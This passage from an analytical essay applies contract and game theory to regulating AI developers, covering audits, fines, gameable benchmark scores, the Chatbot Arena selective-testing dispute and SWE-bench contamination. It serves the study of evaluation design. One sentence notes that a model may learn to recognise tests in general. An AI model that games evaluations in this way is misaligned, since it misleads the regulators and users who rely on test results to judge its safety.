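The standard deviation is that of a careful developer's fine. In the example, a careful developer pays the 20 million fine with probability 0.1, so the standard deviation is 20 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 6 million. The divergence is 0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9 = 2.78, and its square root is 1.67. Multiplying the standard deviation by this square root gives 10 million, which equals what the developer saves by skipping the programme.

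With only two possible signals, every reward rule reaches the ceiling. With three or more, a rule reaches it only if the reward rises and falls in proportion to *d*, because any other variation exposes the developer to risk without adding to the incentive. The smallest possible variance of the reward is the squared saving from a deviation divided by χ², so doubling the saving quadruples the minimum variance.

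If a fine applies only after a disaster, √χ² is only about 0.09 with the disaster odds assumed earlier, so the reward must have a standard deviation of at least 111 million instead of 6 million. If a deviation produces exactly the same signals as careful work, χ² is zero and careful work cannot be enforced.

Independent measures raise the ceiling fast because their values of 1 + χ² multiply. That value is 3.78 for one audit and 3.78² for two independent audits, so a second audit raises χ² to 13.3 and lowers the smallest standard deviation from $6 million to $2.7 million. Ten audits would lower it to about $13,000, but the regulator would then have to charge about $1 billion for ten adverse findings out of ten, which happens to about one in 165 developers that skip the work. The ceiling limits the spread of the payments but not their size, and a developer may be unable to pay the largest ones.

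### Repeated dealings and patience

A developer deals with the same customers, regulators and rivals year after year, and it may fear losing their cooperation more than it fears a fine. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, extend the ceiling to such relationships. Their players value the future by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. In any equilibrium, and for any deviation,

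gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × χ² × variance of the player's payoff ),

where each quantity is an average over the course of the relationship. With the audit from the example every year and δ = 0.9, the factor for patience is √9 = 3, so the developer's yearly payoff needs a standard deviation of at least 2 million instead of 6 million. At δ = 0.99 the minimum is about 0.6 million. A company that expects a single release to decide its market behaves as if δ were low, and the threat of losing cooperation later has little hold on it.

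Incentives grow only with the square root of the weight on the future, so at δ = 0.9 they are not nine times as strong, even though all future years together weigh nine times as much as the present one. To see why, suppose that the other players review the developer's results every *T* periods and withdraw cooperation if too many are bad. A longer review puts more at stake, roughly in proportion to *T*. But luck alone moves the number of bad results by about √*T*, so the chance that any one result decides the review is only about 1/√*T*. The incentive therefore grows with √*T*. The others could make everything depend on the developer's conduct in one particular month, but its conduct in the remaining months would then matter less.

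The strength of the incentive depends on the ratio of χ² to the discount rate, 1 − δ. If the ratio is too small, the players do roughly what they would have done in a single encounter. A regulator that replaces a yearly audit with twelve monthly ones, each with about a twelfth of the evidence, leaves the ratio about the same, because the monthly discount rate is also about a twelfth of the yearly one.

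This limit holds regardless of who sees the evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove it even when a neutral mediator collects every signal and privately advises each player what to do, the arrangement most favourable to cooperation. They also prove a partial converse. If everyone sees the signals and the discount rate is small enough relative to χ², the players can sustain any outcome that leaves all of them better off than a one-shot equilibrium would.

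### Many developers watched together

Suppose a thousand developers agree on safety rules, and once a year the public learns only whether anyone broke them. If nobody ever breaks a rule by accident, this yes-or-no signal is enough to deter violations in a group of any size, because each developer knows that its own violation would change the answer from no to yes. But suppose each developer has a 1% chance each year of breaking a rule by accident. The chance that nobody does is then about 1 in 23,000, so the answer is almost always yes anyway, and a deliberate violation almost never changes it.

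Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, turn this into a general limit. They measure the evidence by its channel capacity *C*, the largest average reduction in uncertainty about the individual players' actions that the public signal can provide. *C* can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible signals. When accidents strike the *N* players independently, the gain from deviating that an average player can resist is at most proportional to √( δ/(1 − δ) × *C*/*N* ). With patience and evidence fixed, quadrupling the number of developers halves the limit. The formula also shows how much more patience or evidence a larger group needs, whereas Pai, Roth and Ullman's result on barely changing signals held patience fixed.

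Evidence with a separate entry for each player avoids this problem because *C* grows with *N*. Examples include ratings on eBay and Airbnb, as well as random auditing, in which each player's result becomes public with some fixed probability. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random auditing performs within a factor of log *N* of the best possible evidence with the same capacity.

Collective punishment does far worse. If all players suffer whenever too many results are bad, cooperation requires patience that grows exponentially with the size of the group. Each player's conduct must affect the chance of punishment enough to deter cheating, but then bad luck also triggers punishment often, and everyone suffers. Large cartels seem to have learned this. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which has more than 7,000 members and accounts for over 90% of Canadian production, monitors each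 member's sales and can search an offender's sugar shack and impound the syrup. It seems to rely on this individual enforcement, rather than fear of a price war, to keep members in line.

### Rich data and lenient cutoffs

A developer's logs may hold thousands of signals about the same decision. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) studies how a principal should use so many signals. In its model, a risk-averse agent chooses one action, and the principal then sees *n* independent signals of it. The paper analyzes how fast the cost of getting careful work approaches, as *n* grows, what it would be if the principal could see the action directly.

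Under the best possible contract, the excess cost over the ideal shrinks exponentially with the number of signals, *n*. The rate depends on how hard it is to distinguish careful work from the least detectable of the cheaper deviations, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the agent deviates). A contract with only two levels of pay, high for passing and low for failing, achieves the same rate. Under linear pay, which adds or subtracts a little for each signal, the excess cost shrinks only in proportion to 1/*n*. In Frick and colleagues' worked example, the ideal cost is 16.1. With 20 signals, linear pay costs about 0.65 more than that, and the best pass-or-fail contract costs at most 0.004 more. Linear pay is cheaper than the pass-or-fail contract only when there are very few signals.

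The cutoff for fining a developer has to be lenient. Suppose the developer pays a fine if its average score on 20 independent checks of its work falls below the cutoff. Each score has a standard deviation of 1, and its expected value is 1 if the developer ran the safety programme and 0 if it skipped it.

| Cutoff | Careful developers fined | Skippers who escape | Smallest fine that deters (millions) | Standard deviation of a careful developer's payment (millions) |
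|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 10.3 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 33% | 14.9 | 0.08 |

The lenient cutoff lets a third of skippers escape, but the regulator can make up for that by raising the fine by less than half. In return, a careful developer bears almost no risk. Under linear pay, a careful developer bears more risk because its pay changes with every random variation in its average score.

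For the same reason, a principal with plenty of data should prefer evidence that rarely raises false alarms. Frick and colleagues compare a signal that catches 80% of deviations with a 1% false alarm rate to one that catches 99% with a 20% false alarm rate. The first brings the cost down about twice as fast, at a rate of 3.2 per signal against 1.5.

Several of the assumptions fit AI audits badly, most importantly the assumption that errors average out. Frick and colleagues allow some dependence between signals, such as the correlation between successive readings of one machine, but the questions in a benchmark may share an author, a format and an automated grader, so their errors may all be correlated. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, the average score on a thousand questions, or even a million, is only about as precise as the average on ten independent ones.

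A developer can also change its behaviour while the data come in. When Frick and colleagues let the agent revise its action *T* times, the speed falls by a factor of *T*, so a developer that can change course every quarter must supply about four times as much data as one that decides once a year. If it can deviate by arbitrarily small amounts, for example by trimming a programme by 1%, the exponential speed disappears. Their model also assumes that every deviation changes the distribution of the signals, so the result doesn't cover gaming that leaves the signals unchanged. The score in their contracts is built from likelihood ratios, which a regulator can hardly know for a new kind of negligence.

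### When the fine has a cap

A statute or the developer's ability to pay may limit the fine. If skipping the programme saves 10 million and the fine is capped at 15 million, the probability of a fine must be at least 10/15, or 67 percentage points, higher for a skipper than for a careful developer. If the audit wrongly accuses 10% of careful developers, it must catch at least 77% of skippers. With a cap of 11 million and the same rate of false alarms, even an audit that caught every skipper would not be enough. If the cap is below 10 million, the fine alone cannot make the programme worthwhile, however good the evidence.

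Zhu (2018), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, separates two qualities of evidence that matter here. The difference between the two probabilities is its incentive power, and it determines how large the punishment must be. The ratio between them is its statistical power, and it determines how much punishment falls on agents who did nothing wrong. A principal with two independent audits, each with the accuracy assumed so far, can choose between them:

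| Rule | Careful developers fined | Skippers fined | Smallest fine that deters (millions) | Average payment by a careful developer (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, fine if adverse | 10% | 60% | 20 | 2.0 |
| Two audits, fine if either is adverse | 19% | 84% | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| Two audits, fine only if both are adverse | 1% | 36% | 28.6 | 0.3 |

If fines are capped at 30 million, a regulator can wait for two adverse findings before fining a developer, and it will seldom fine a careful one. If the cap is 16 million, it must fine on a single adverse finding, which is weaker evidence. A low cap therefore protects negligent developers from large fines but also makes careful developers pay more often.

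Limited liability also reduces the benefit of rich data. Frick and colleagues consider a principal who cannot lower an agent's pay enough to recover what the agent gains from the scheme. Skippers who pass now raise the principal's costs, because the principal must increase the reward for passing to preserve the incentive. Careful agents collect the higher reward too, and the principal cannot recover it by lowering base pay. The best cutoff is then the symmetric one, and convergence is slower. With the normally distributed scores in the cutoff example, the principal needs about four times as many signals for the same rate of improvement.

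More precise evidence can even weaken the incentive. *Does improved information improve incentives?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) studies an agent who earns nothing unless its result exceeds a threshold. As a simple example with a fixed bonus, suppose that careful developers average 70 on a test, careless ones average 60, and the bonus requires 90. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20, careful developers win the bonus 16% of the time and careless ones 7%. If a better test halves the standard deviation, the figures fall to 2.3% and 0.1%. Careful work then adds only 2 percentage points to the chance of a bonus instead of 9, because even careful developers need a large random error in their favor to reach 90. With a target of 65, the better test would strengthen the incentive. The paper finds that when the principal sets the contract optimally, precision likewise strengthens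 incentives if the threshold is low and weakens them if it is high.

Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, reach a similar conclusion for penalties that set in sharply above a critical level of shirking. One explanation is that an agent keeps a safe distance from the limit when they know the measurement is rough, but can go right up to the limit once they know the measurement is exact.

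### Many measures and rare failures

Suppose an audit consists of 100 independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of looking abnormal for a developer that did everything right. The chance that at least one looks abnormal is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so a regulator that fines developers for any abnormal measure would fine nearly all of them. If skipping the programme shifts one measure by three standard deviations, a developer that skips it has a 99.9% chance of a fine, only half a percentage point higher. Deterring a developer that would save 10 million by skipping would then take a fine of almost 1.9 billion.

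The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from each measure. If each has only a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a careful developer's chance of a fine is about 5%. But the regulator now catches the skipper through the measure that shifted only 39% of the time instead of 91%, and the necessary fine is about 27 million. The fine has to be this large because the regulator doesn't know in advance which measure will shift. If it did and looked only at that one, a fine of less than 12 million would be enough.

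The best way to combine the measures depends on how the skipper's neglect is spread across them. Suppose it shifts each of the 100 measures by 0.3 standard deviations. Testing each one separately at the strict level catches 13% of skippers. Their sum shifts by three standard deviations, so a single test of the sum catches 91% with a 5% false-alarm rate. But if the neglect affects only one measure, the sum hardly moves. A regulator that knew which deviation to expect could use the likelihood ratio to choose a method. Dependence between the measures also matters. If all 100 always moved together, the false-alarm rate would stay at 5%, and there would in effect be only one measure.

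Ruling out rare failures requires very large samples. To rule out, at 95% confidence, that a model fails dangerously as often as once in a million uses, a tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure, the smallest *n* for which (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ is at most 0.05. If a person spent one minute on each transcript, reading them would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, so 3 million rewordings of a thousand prompts would not be enough.

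Good models can also fail such a standard. A model that fails on average once in 2 million uses has half the allowed failure rate, but it gets through 3 million trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

Deterring neglect can take much less evidence than certifying a model. Suppose a careful developer's model fails once in a million uses and a neglected one fails ten times as often. In 300,000 trials, the careful model has a 26% chance of failing at least once and the neglected one has a 95% chance. The test result proves very little about any particular model, but if any failure brings a fine, neglect raises the chance of being fined by 69 percentage points. A fine of 14.5 million is then enough to deter a developer who would save 10 million through neglect. If neglect only doubles the failure rate, the increase is only 19 points and the fine must be about 52 million.

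### Evidence at the principal's discretion

Under Holmström's principle, more information can't hurt a principal who commits to a rule for using it. Zhu studies a case in which the principal alone sees the evidence and cannot prove what it saw. An employer watches a worker, reports "pass" or "fail" each period, and after a "fail" may dismiss the worker with a probability fixed by contract. The employer must be indifferent between the two reports, or it would always make the one with the higher payoff. Zhu argues that the employer will therefore use its reports to get as much effort as possible in the current period, which means reporting "fail" after any signal that is even slightly more likely when the worker slacks.

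At first the employer can observe only a rare accident that becomes less likely with effort, and the threat of dismissal makes the worker try. Then the employer adds a noisy productivity score that moves up or down each period with nearly equal probability, and slightly more often up if the worker tries. Over very short periods, effort changes the probability of a drop in the score much more than the probability of an accident. If an idle worker has about one accident a year and each period lasts a ten-thousandth of a year, the effect on the score is 50 times as large. The employer therefore reports "fail" whenever the score drops, which is about half the time, however hard the worker tries. Dismissing people that often would destroy far too much value, so the two sides sign a contract in which a "fail" has no consequences. The worker then makes no effort, and the employer is worse off than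 without the score.

According to Zhu, the collapse requires new evidence that has weak statistical power, strong incentive power and frequent bad readings. An unverifiable alarm that goes off constantly in a laboratory's logs could have all three properties. The collapse also depends on the disputed assumption that the principal cannot commit to a sensible way of reporting the evidence. In earlier models of private monitoring, the principal can commit, so better information never makes the principal worse off. Zhu considers such commitment implausible when nobody else can check the evidence.

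A regulator can avoid the trap if its evidence is verifiable and its rule for using that evidence is binding, because it can then leave the weak signal out of the rule. A principal that must rely on its own judgement can look less often. In Zhu's model, it helps to replace detailed data with an occasional reading of cumulative results, because each reading is then much stronger evidence. Delivering the same detailed data in batches does not help, because the employer would still judge the worker only by the final day's data. The best interval between readings is long enough for luck to average out but short enough for the threat of dismissal to matter from the start. *Better monitoring … Worse outcome?* (Zhu, 2024), the published version, describes the danger as a temptation to punish excessively, which leads workers to demand contracts with only a small threat of punishment.

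## Rewarding many measures when some can be gamed

A developer decides how much effort to make and how to divide it among tasks. Its staff can read transcripts, look for previously unseen failures, or train the model on material that resembles the next benchmark. When a reward depends on only some of this work, the unrewarded work competes with the rewarded work for the same staff.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the best reward for measurable work may be small or zero when other important work goes unmeasured. In one of their examples, paying teachers by their pupils' scores on basic-skills tests would give them a reason to spend less time on writing and creative thinking, which the tests miss. Teachers might also cheat. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to the state's basic-skills test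 to improve her rating.

Suppose each extra hour of measured work takes half an hour away from unmeasured work that is worth just as much per hour. The principal then gains only half of what it seems to gain, so the best reward is half the value of the measured work if the measurement is exact, and less if it is noisy. If the unmeasured work loses a whole hour, the best reward is zero. But measured work can also make unmeasured work easier. Complete logs, for example, make it easier to investigate strange behaviour, so a principal that can measure only the logs has a reason to reward them more strongly.

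Sometimes any reward for measured results does harm. For example, a homeowner can see whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works, and a careless job is worthless. A bonus for punctuality makes the builder focus only on the schedule, so a fixed fee is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee and has no preference about how to divide it between speed and care.

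AI developers may not fit that assumption. If customers already pay for faster releases, a regulator that offers no reward for safety leaves the incentive to rush in place. It could instead restrict the competing work, for example by forbidding a release until a review has finished. Holmström and Milgrom treat such constraints as a substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A laboratory could pay one team by the number of known vulnerabilities it fixes, and pay a fixed salary to the people who look for unknown ones.

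### A score that effort and gaming both raise

Suppose a regulator sees two measures of a developer's safety work. One is a test score, which equals real effort *a* plus gaming *g* plus noise with variance 0.5. The other is a field record of how the model behaves after release, which equals *a* plus noise with variance 3. The field record is much less precise, but gaming doesn't affect it. Effort costs the developer *a*²/2 and gaming costs *g*²/2. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the regulator, and gaming is worth nothing.

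The regulator pays a fixed sum, plus *w*₁ for each point on the test and *w*₂ for each point on the field record. The developer increases each activity until another unit costs as much as it earns, so *a* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ and *g* = *w*₁. With a risk aversion of 1, it also bears a cost equal to half the variance of its pay. The total surplus for both sides is

(*w*₁ + *w*₂) − (*w*₁ + *w*₂)²/2 − *w*₁²/2 − (0.5*w*₁² + 3*w*₂²)/2.

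The terms are the value of the effort, its cost, the cost of gaming and the cost of risk. The fixed sum cancels out because it only moves money from one side to the other.

If gaming is impossible, the third term disappears, and the surplus is largest when 1 − (*w*₁ + *w*₂) equals both 0.5*w*₁ and 3*w*₂. This gives *w*₁ = 0.6 and *w*₂ = 0.1. If gaming is possible, the surplus is largest when 1 − (*w*₁ + *w*₂) equals both 1.5*w*₁ and 3*w*₂, which gives *w*₁ = 1/3 and *w*₂ = 1/6.

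| Situation | Weight on test | Weight on field record | Total incentive for real effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming impossible | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Gaming possible, weights unchanged | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Gaming possible, best weights | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Gaming ten times cheaper, best weights | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The regulator expects gaming to inflate the scores and lowers the fixed sum to match. Gaming still causes a loss because developers waste money on it and have a weaker incentive for real effort. It has the same effect on the best weights as extra noise, as Holmström and Milgrom note it can. In this example, the effect is the same as raising the test's variance from 0.5 to 1.5. Each measure's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, so the ratio of the test's weight to the other measure's falls from 6:1 to 2:1.

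Adding measures does little to strengthen incentives if the same trick raises them all. Suppose the regulator adds an unlimited number of tests, each with its own noise, but training on test-like material raises every score. Averaging the scores removes the noise but not the effect of gaming, so the total incentive rises only from 0.5 to 0.57. Adding four independent measures instead, each as noisy and as hard to game as the field record, would raise it to 0.7, the level it had when gaming was impossible.

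### When real work can compete with gaming

In that model, effort and gaming have separate costs. They could instead use the same staff hours, with an hour of either raising the test score equally. Even a small weight on the field record would then make effort the better choice, because effort also raises the field record.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies this kind of choice in general. In its classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the exam or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to the exam or homework mark respectively. If the teacher counts only one of the marks, cheating on that one earns more than studying. If both count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3. When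 marks rise in proportion to hours, studying is the better choice as long as neither mark counts more than twice as much as the other.

If an hour of cheating adds 5 points to one mark, no weighting of the two marks makes studying the best choice. Ten hours of studying raise both marks by 20 points, but cheating does the same in eight hours, leaving two hours to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum of the measures makes the desired effort optimal whenever the agent can't replace that effort with a smaller amount of other effort that leaves every measure at least as high. If every weighted sum fails, a more complicated rule can succeed only if it sometimes punishes an improvement. The proof uses the same duality as Hermalin and Katz's condition for enforcing an action.

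A regulator could therefore choose tests whose scores all rise with real safety work but that developers must game one at a time. But Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that effort determines the measures without noise, and that the evaluator knows how much each activity raises each measure. They also assume that the agent has a fixed amount of effort and uses all of it, so the rule only has to direct that effort, not induce it. A developer could instead cut its safety budget. And if a model learns to recognise tests in general, gaming one more test may take almost no extra effort.

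### Trusting a score less than the data suggest

A regulator that uses scores to decide how much scrutiny each model needs, rather than to reward effort, wants its ratings to match the models' true quality. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that such a regulator should commit to reacting less to a gameable score than the data would justify.

In their model, agents (here, AI developers) differ in natural quality and in gaming ability. An agent's score is its natural quality plus the product of its gaming ability and the weight the designer puts on the score. If every developer gamed equally well, the designer could subtract the same amount from each score. Differences in gaming ability cause the harm, because a high score may then reflect either a good AI model or a developer skilled at raising scores.

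Suppose quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. A designer who calibrates its rule on data from before anyone had a reason to game gives the score a weight of 1. Once developers start gaming the score, the average squared error of the ratings becomes 1, no better than giving every model the same rating. If the designer keeps re-estimating the weight from new data, it settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The weight that minimizes the error is 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

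At 0.68 the designer makes the best use of the scores, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative. Once developers have adjusted, however, a weight of 0.74 would make the best use of the new scores, so the designer has to commit to keeping the lower one. Buyers in a competitive market can't coordinate on a lower weight, because any buyer that ignored useful information would only hurt itself. Frankel and Kartik therefore see 0.68 as a prediction of the weight a market would use, and as a possible reason for government intervention.

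The improvement in this example is only about 9%, but it can be much larger when the developers with the worst models are also the best at gaming. The result can reverse if the designer also values gaming ability, for example because the skill that raises the score is useful in deployment. The model treats the manipulation as pure gaming, so it can't show whether a lower weight would discourage real improvement.

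Ian Ball's work on scoring strategic agents, as Frankel and Kartik summarise it, covers several measures at once. An intermediary fixes a formula for combining them into one score, but cannot control how others use that score. Benchmark publishers are in this position. Suppose they can combine the gameable score with a field record that has an error variance of 1 and that nobody can game:

| Who commits to what | Weight on gameable score | Weight on field record | Average squared error |
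|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody commits | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| The publisher fixes the formula, and users react as they like | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| One body fixes both the formula and the decisions | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

The publisher achieves about 70% of the possible improvement without any power over the users. Ball finds that, under certain conditions, full commitment reduces the weight on every measure, but here the field record gains weight because developers can't game it.

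### Tests that allow for falsification

A regulator may have to approve or reject a model outright. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies how to design a test when the applicant can secretly alter what goes into it, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests. The best test sets a higher standard than the regulator needs.

Suppose models have true safety scores between 50 and 100, and the regulator wants to approve those that score at least 70. Approval is worth 100 million to the developer, and falsifying the score costs 5 million per point. If the pass mark is 70, a developer whose model has a true score of 55 would pay 75 million to pass. If the pass mark is 90, a model with a true score of 69 would need 105 million of falsification, which is more than approval is worth. A model with a true score of 80 can still pass, for 50 million. The higher mark therefore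 leads to approval for every model with a true score of at least 70 and no others, although many of the approved models' reported scores are false.

If falsification costs only 2.5 million per point, no pass mark keeps all the bad models out. Even with a pass mark of 100, a model that deserves 69 could pass for 77.5 million. The best test keeps the mark at 100 but gives a model that honestly scores 69 a 22.5% chance of approval. Its developer can then expect 22.5 million from honesty, the same as from falsifying, and the regulator rejects the model most of the time. If falsification is cheaper still, the regulator may have to reject some models with top scores as well. If it is free, a test is useful only when the regulator can detect falsification. The regulator can then lower a score by the amount of falsification it finds, which works best when the test has more grades than pass and fail.

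Regulators would find this hard to defend, because they would knowingly approve some models that fail the standard. They would also have to know what falsification costs. Perez-Richet and Skreta judge a test only by the accuracy of its approvals, so the 50 million that a compliant developer spends on false results doesn't count against it. They also assume that a model's true quality is fixed before testing, so their theory covers which models to approve, not how to make developers build better ones.

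### What developers do with AI benchmarks

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies privately tested many versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

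Picking the best of several scores raises the result partly because the versions differ and partly because of luck. To isolate the effect of luck, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance can explain the gap, but a company allowed to choose would publish the 1,069. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of three identical versions gains about 8 points on average, and the best of 27 gains about 20. The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on different benchmarks. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

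The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points for testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the size of the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks as new votes arrive. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to every provider. It promised that if more than 10 versions had been in testing at once, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

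Fresh votes remove the luck, but a developer still gains by choosing, from many versions, the one that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a service to developers, who can find their best models this way. That is fair if a buyer wants what the voters want, but a buyer who reads the score as a measure of general ability will be misled. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that an earlier Arena reply avoided this point, and he argued that a company that can hide its other scores has a strong incentive to game the leaderboard. Both sides have interests in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

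Singh, Nan and colleagues also tested whether access to Arena's data helps. They trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data, with either none or 70% of it from Arena. The Arena data raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate set of questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Gaming would produce this pattern, but so could honest training for conversation. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The paper reports a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena results, but a correlation across existing models doesn't prove that training on Arena data would change both results equally.

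Some of this behaviour was clearly deliberate, since developers know when they are testing 27 versions, though comparing several candidates is also ordinary engineering. Meta's Maverick is a more suspicious case. It reached second place in April 2025 and then disappointed users. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

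Scores can also rise by accident. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems from popular open-source software. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in models' training data. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated for this reason. OpenAI also audited the 138 problems that its o3 model often failed to solve and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4%. Theory Delta, a guide for software builders, divides most of these into overly strict tests (35.5%), such as those requiring function names that the problem never mentions, and tests of features the problem doesn't describe (18.8%).

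About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%) are flawed. If a model that hadn't seen the answers could solve none of them, it would score at most about 84%, and a higher score would suggest that the model had seen the answers. Flawed tests lower the scores of capable models and contamination raises scores, so an outsider can't tell from the total which error is larger.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later reported that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that it had audited this benchmark too. Pass rates alone can't show how much of that increase was real improvement.

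Penalties for deliberate gaming don't deter accidental contamination, but developers have some control over it. Searching the training data for benchmark questions costs money and can lower the developer's score, so a large reward for the score discourages the search. A regulator could require the search and reduce the weight of any benchmark whose questions turned up.

### Secret tests, new tests and real outcomes

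Keeping the test questions secret makes gaming less effective. In the model with a test score and a field record, suppose secrecy halves the amount by which each unit of gaming raises the score. The best weights become 0.5 on the test and 0.125 on the field record, and the total incentive rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that a rule stays secret for long, because people learn about it by watching its decisions, and insiders gain an advantage over everyone else. Private testing speeds up this learning. A developer that gets 27 scores back from a secret test can learn a great deal about what the test rewards without seeing a question. Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend a public limit, such as three versions at a time for each provider, and permanent publication of every score. The limit would reduce both how much a developer can gain by luck and how much it can learn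 about the test.

Too much secrecy can also misdirect honest effort. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models agents who don't fully know the rule or how their actions affect the measures. A developer in that position may work hard on the wrong thing. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) argues that publishing an algorithm can help the decision maker, because users then compete harder on features that cause good outcomes, which better users can improve more easily. A regulator can get much of the benefits of both secrecy and transparency by publishing what a test covers and how it scores answers, while keeping the questions secret.

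If test questions are kept secret, someone still needs to be able to check them. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified came to light because OpenAI could examine the problems, but the private evaluators discussed in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) hide some or all of their methods. An independent reviewer with access to the questions could look for faulty tests without revealing the questions to developers.

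New questions protect against contamination, since a model can't have trained on a question written after its training ended. They protect less against a developer that trains its model on similar questions. Chatbot Arena receives new questions from its users every day, but training on old Arena data still doubled the share of wins on ArenaHard. Changing the type of question would help more, but scores from different years would no longer be comparable, and each new test could have its own flaws.

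Outcomes after release, such as incidents and users' complaints, are harder than test scores to improve without improving the model, so they deserve more weight as the cost of gaming falls. In the two-measure model, the field record of these outcomes should count for more than the test once gaming costs less than two-fifths of what it did originally, even though the record is six times as noisy. But serious failures are rare, and a developer that controls the logs can hide smaller ones. If it can inflate the field record at the same cost as the test, the best weights become 0.35 on the test and 0.13 on the record. Reports from users and other companies are therefore more valuable than the developer's own count, even when they are less complete.

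## Deciding when and what to audit

In the running example, the regulator audits every developer every year. Each audit takes skilled staff and computing time, so a regulator with many developers to watch would like to audit less often without making neglect more attractive.

Economists call this problem costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied people whose endowments vary at random and are known only to their owners unless someone pays to verify them. Townsend used this to explain why simple debt contracts are common, because a lender needs to examine the borrower's books only if the borrower fails to repay. A regulator has to check the good reports instead, because a developer gives up nothing by claiming good results, whereas a borrower who claims to be doing well has to repay.

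### Random audits and larger fines

The regulator doesn't have to audit every developer if it can raise the fine. In the running example, an audit produces an adverse finding for 60% of developers that skipped the safety programme and 10% of those that ran it. If the regulator audits every developer, skipping raises the chance of a fine by 50 percentage points, and a fine of 20 million is just large enough to offset the 10 million a developer saves by skipping. If it audits each developer with a probability of 25%, skipping raises the chance of a fine by only 12.5 percentage points, so the fine must be 10/0.125, or 80 million.

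Careful developers still pay 2 million on average. If an audit costs 1 million, the regulator now spends 250,000 per developer. But careful developers bear more risk, because the standard deviation of their payment rises from 6 million to 12.5 million. Limited liability also sets a minimum audit rate. If a developer can pay at most 40 million, the regulator must audit at least half the time.

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png developed Townsend's approach and showed that, in very general circumstances, a principal who checks taxpayers' incomes does best to audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers whose reports turn out to be true. The reward can replace part of the fine. At an audit rate of 25%, a fine of 40 million for an adverse finding and a reward of 40 million for a clean one deter skipping as well as a fine of 80 million does. After fines, the rewards cost the regulator an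 average of 8 million per careful developer, which it can recover by charging every developer a fee of 8 million. A developer can then lose at most 48 million.

Auditing before a release makes a heavier punishment possible. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, note that a planner who audits before handing out a resource can withhold it from anyone caught lying, whereas a recipient audited afterward has already had some of the benefit. If a release is worth 100 million to a developer, blocking it costs the developer more than the 80 million fine, and works even if the developer doesn't have the cash to pay a fine.

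### When the regulator decides case by case

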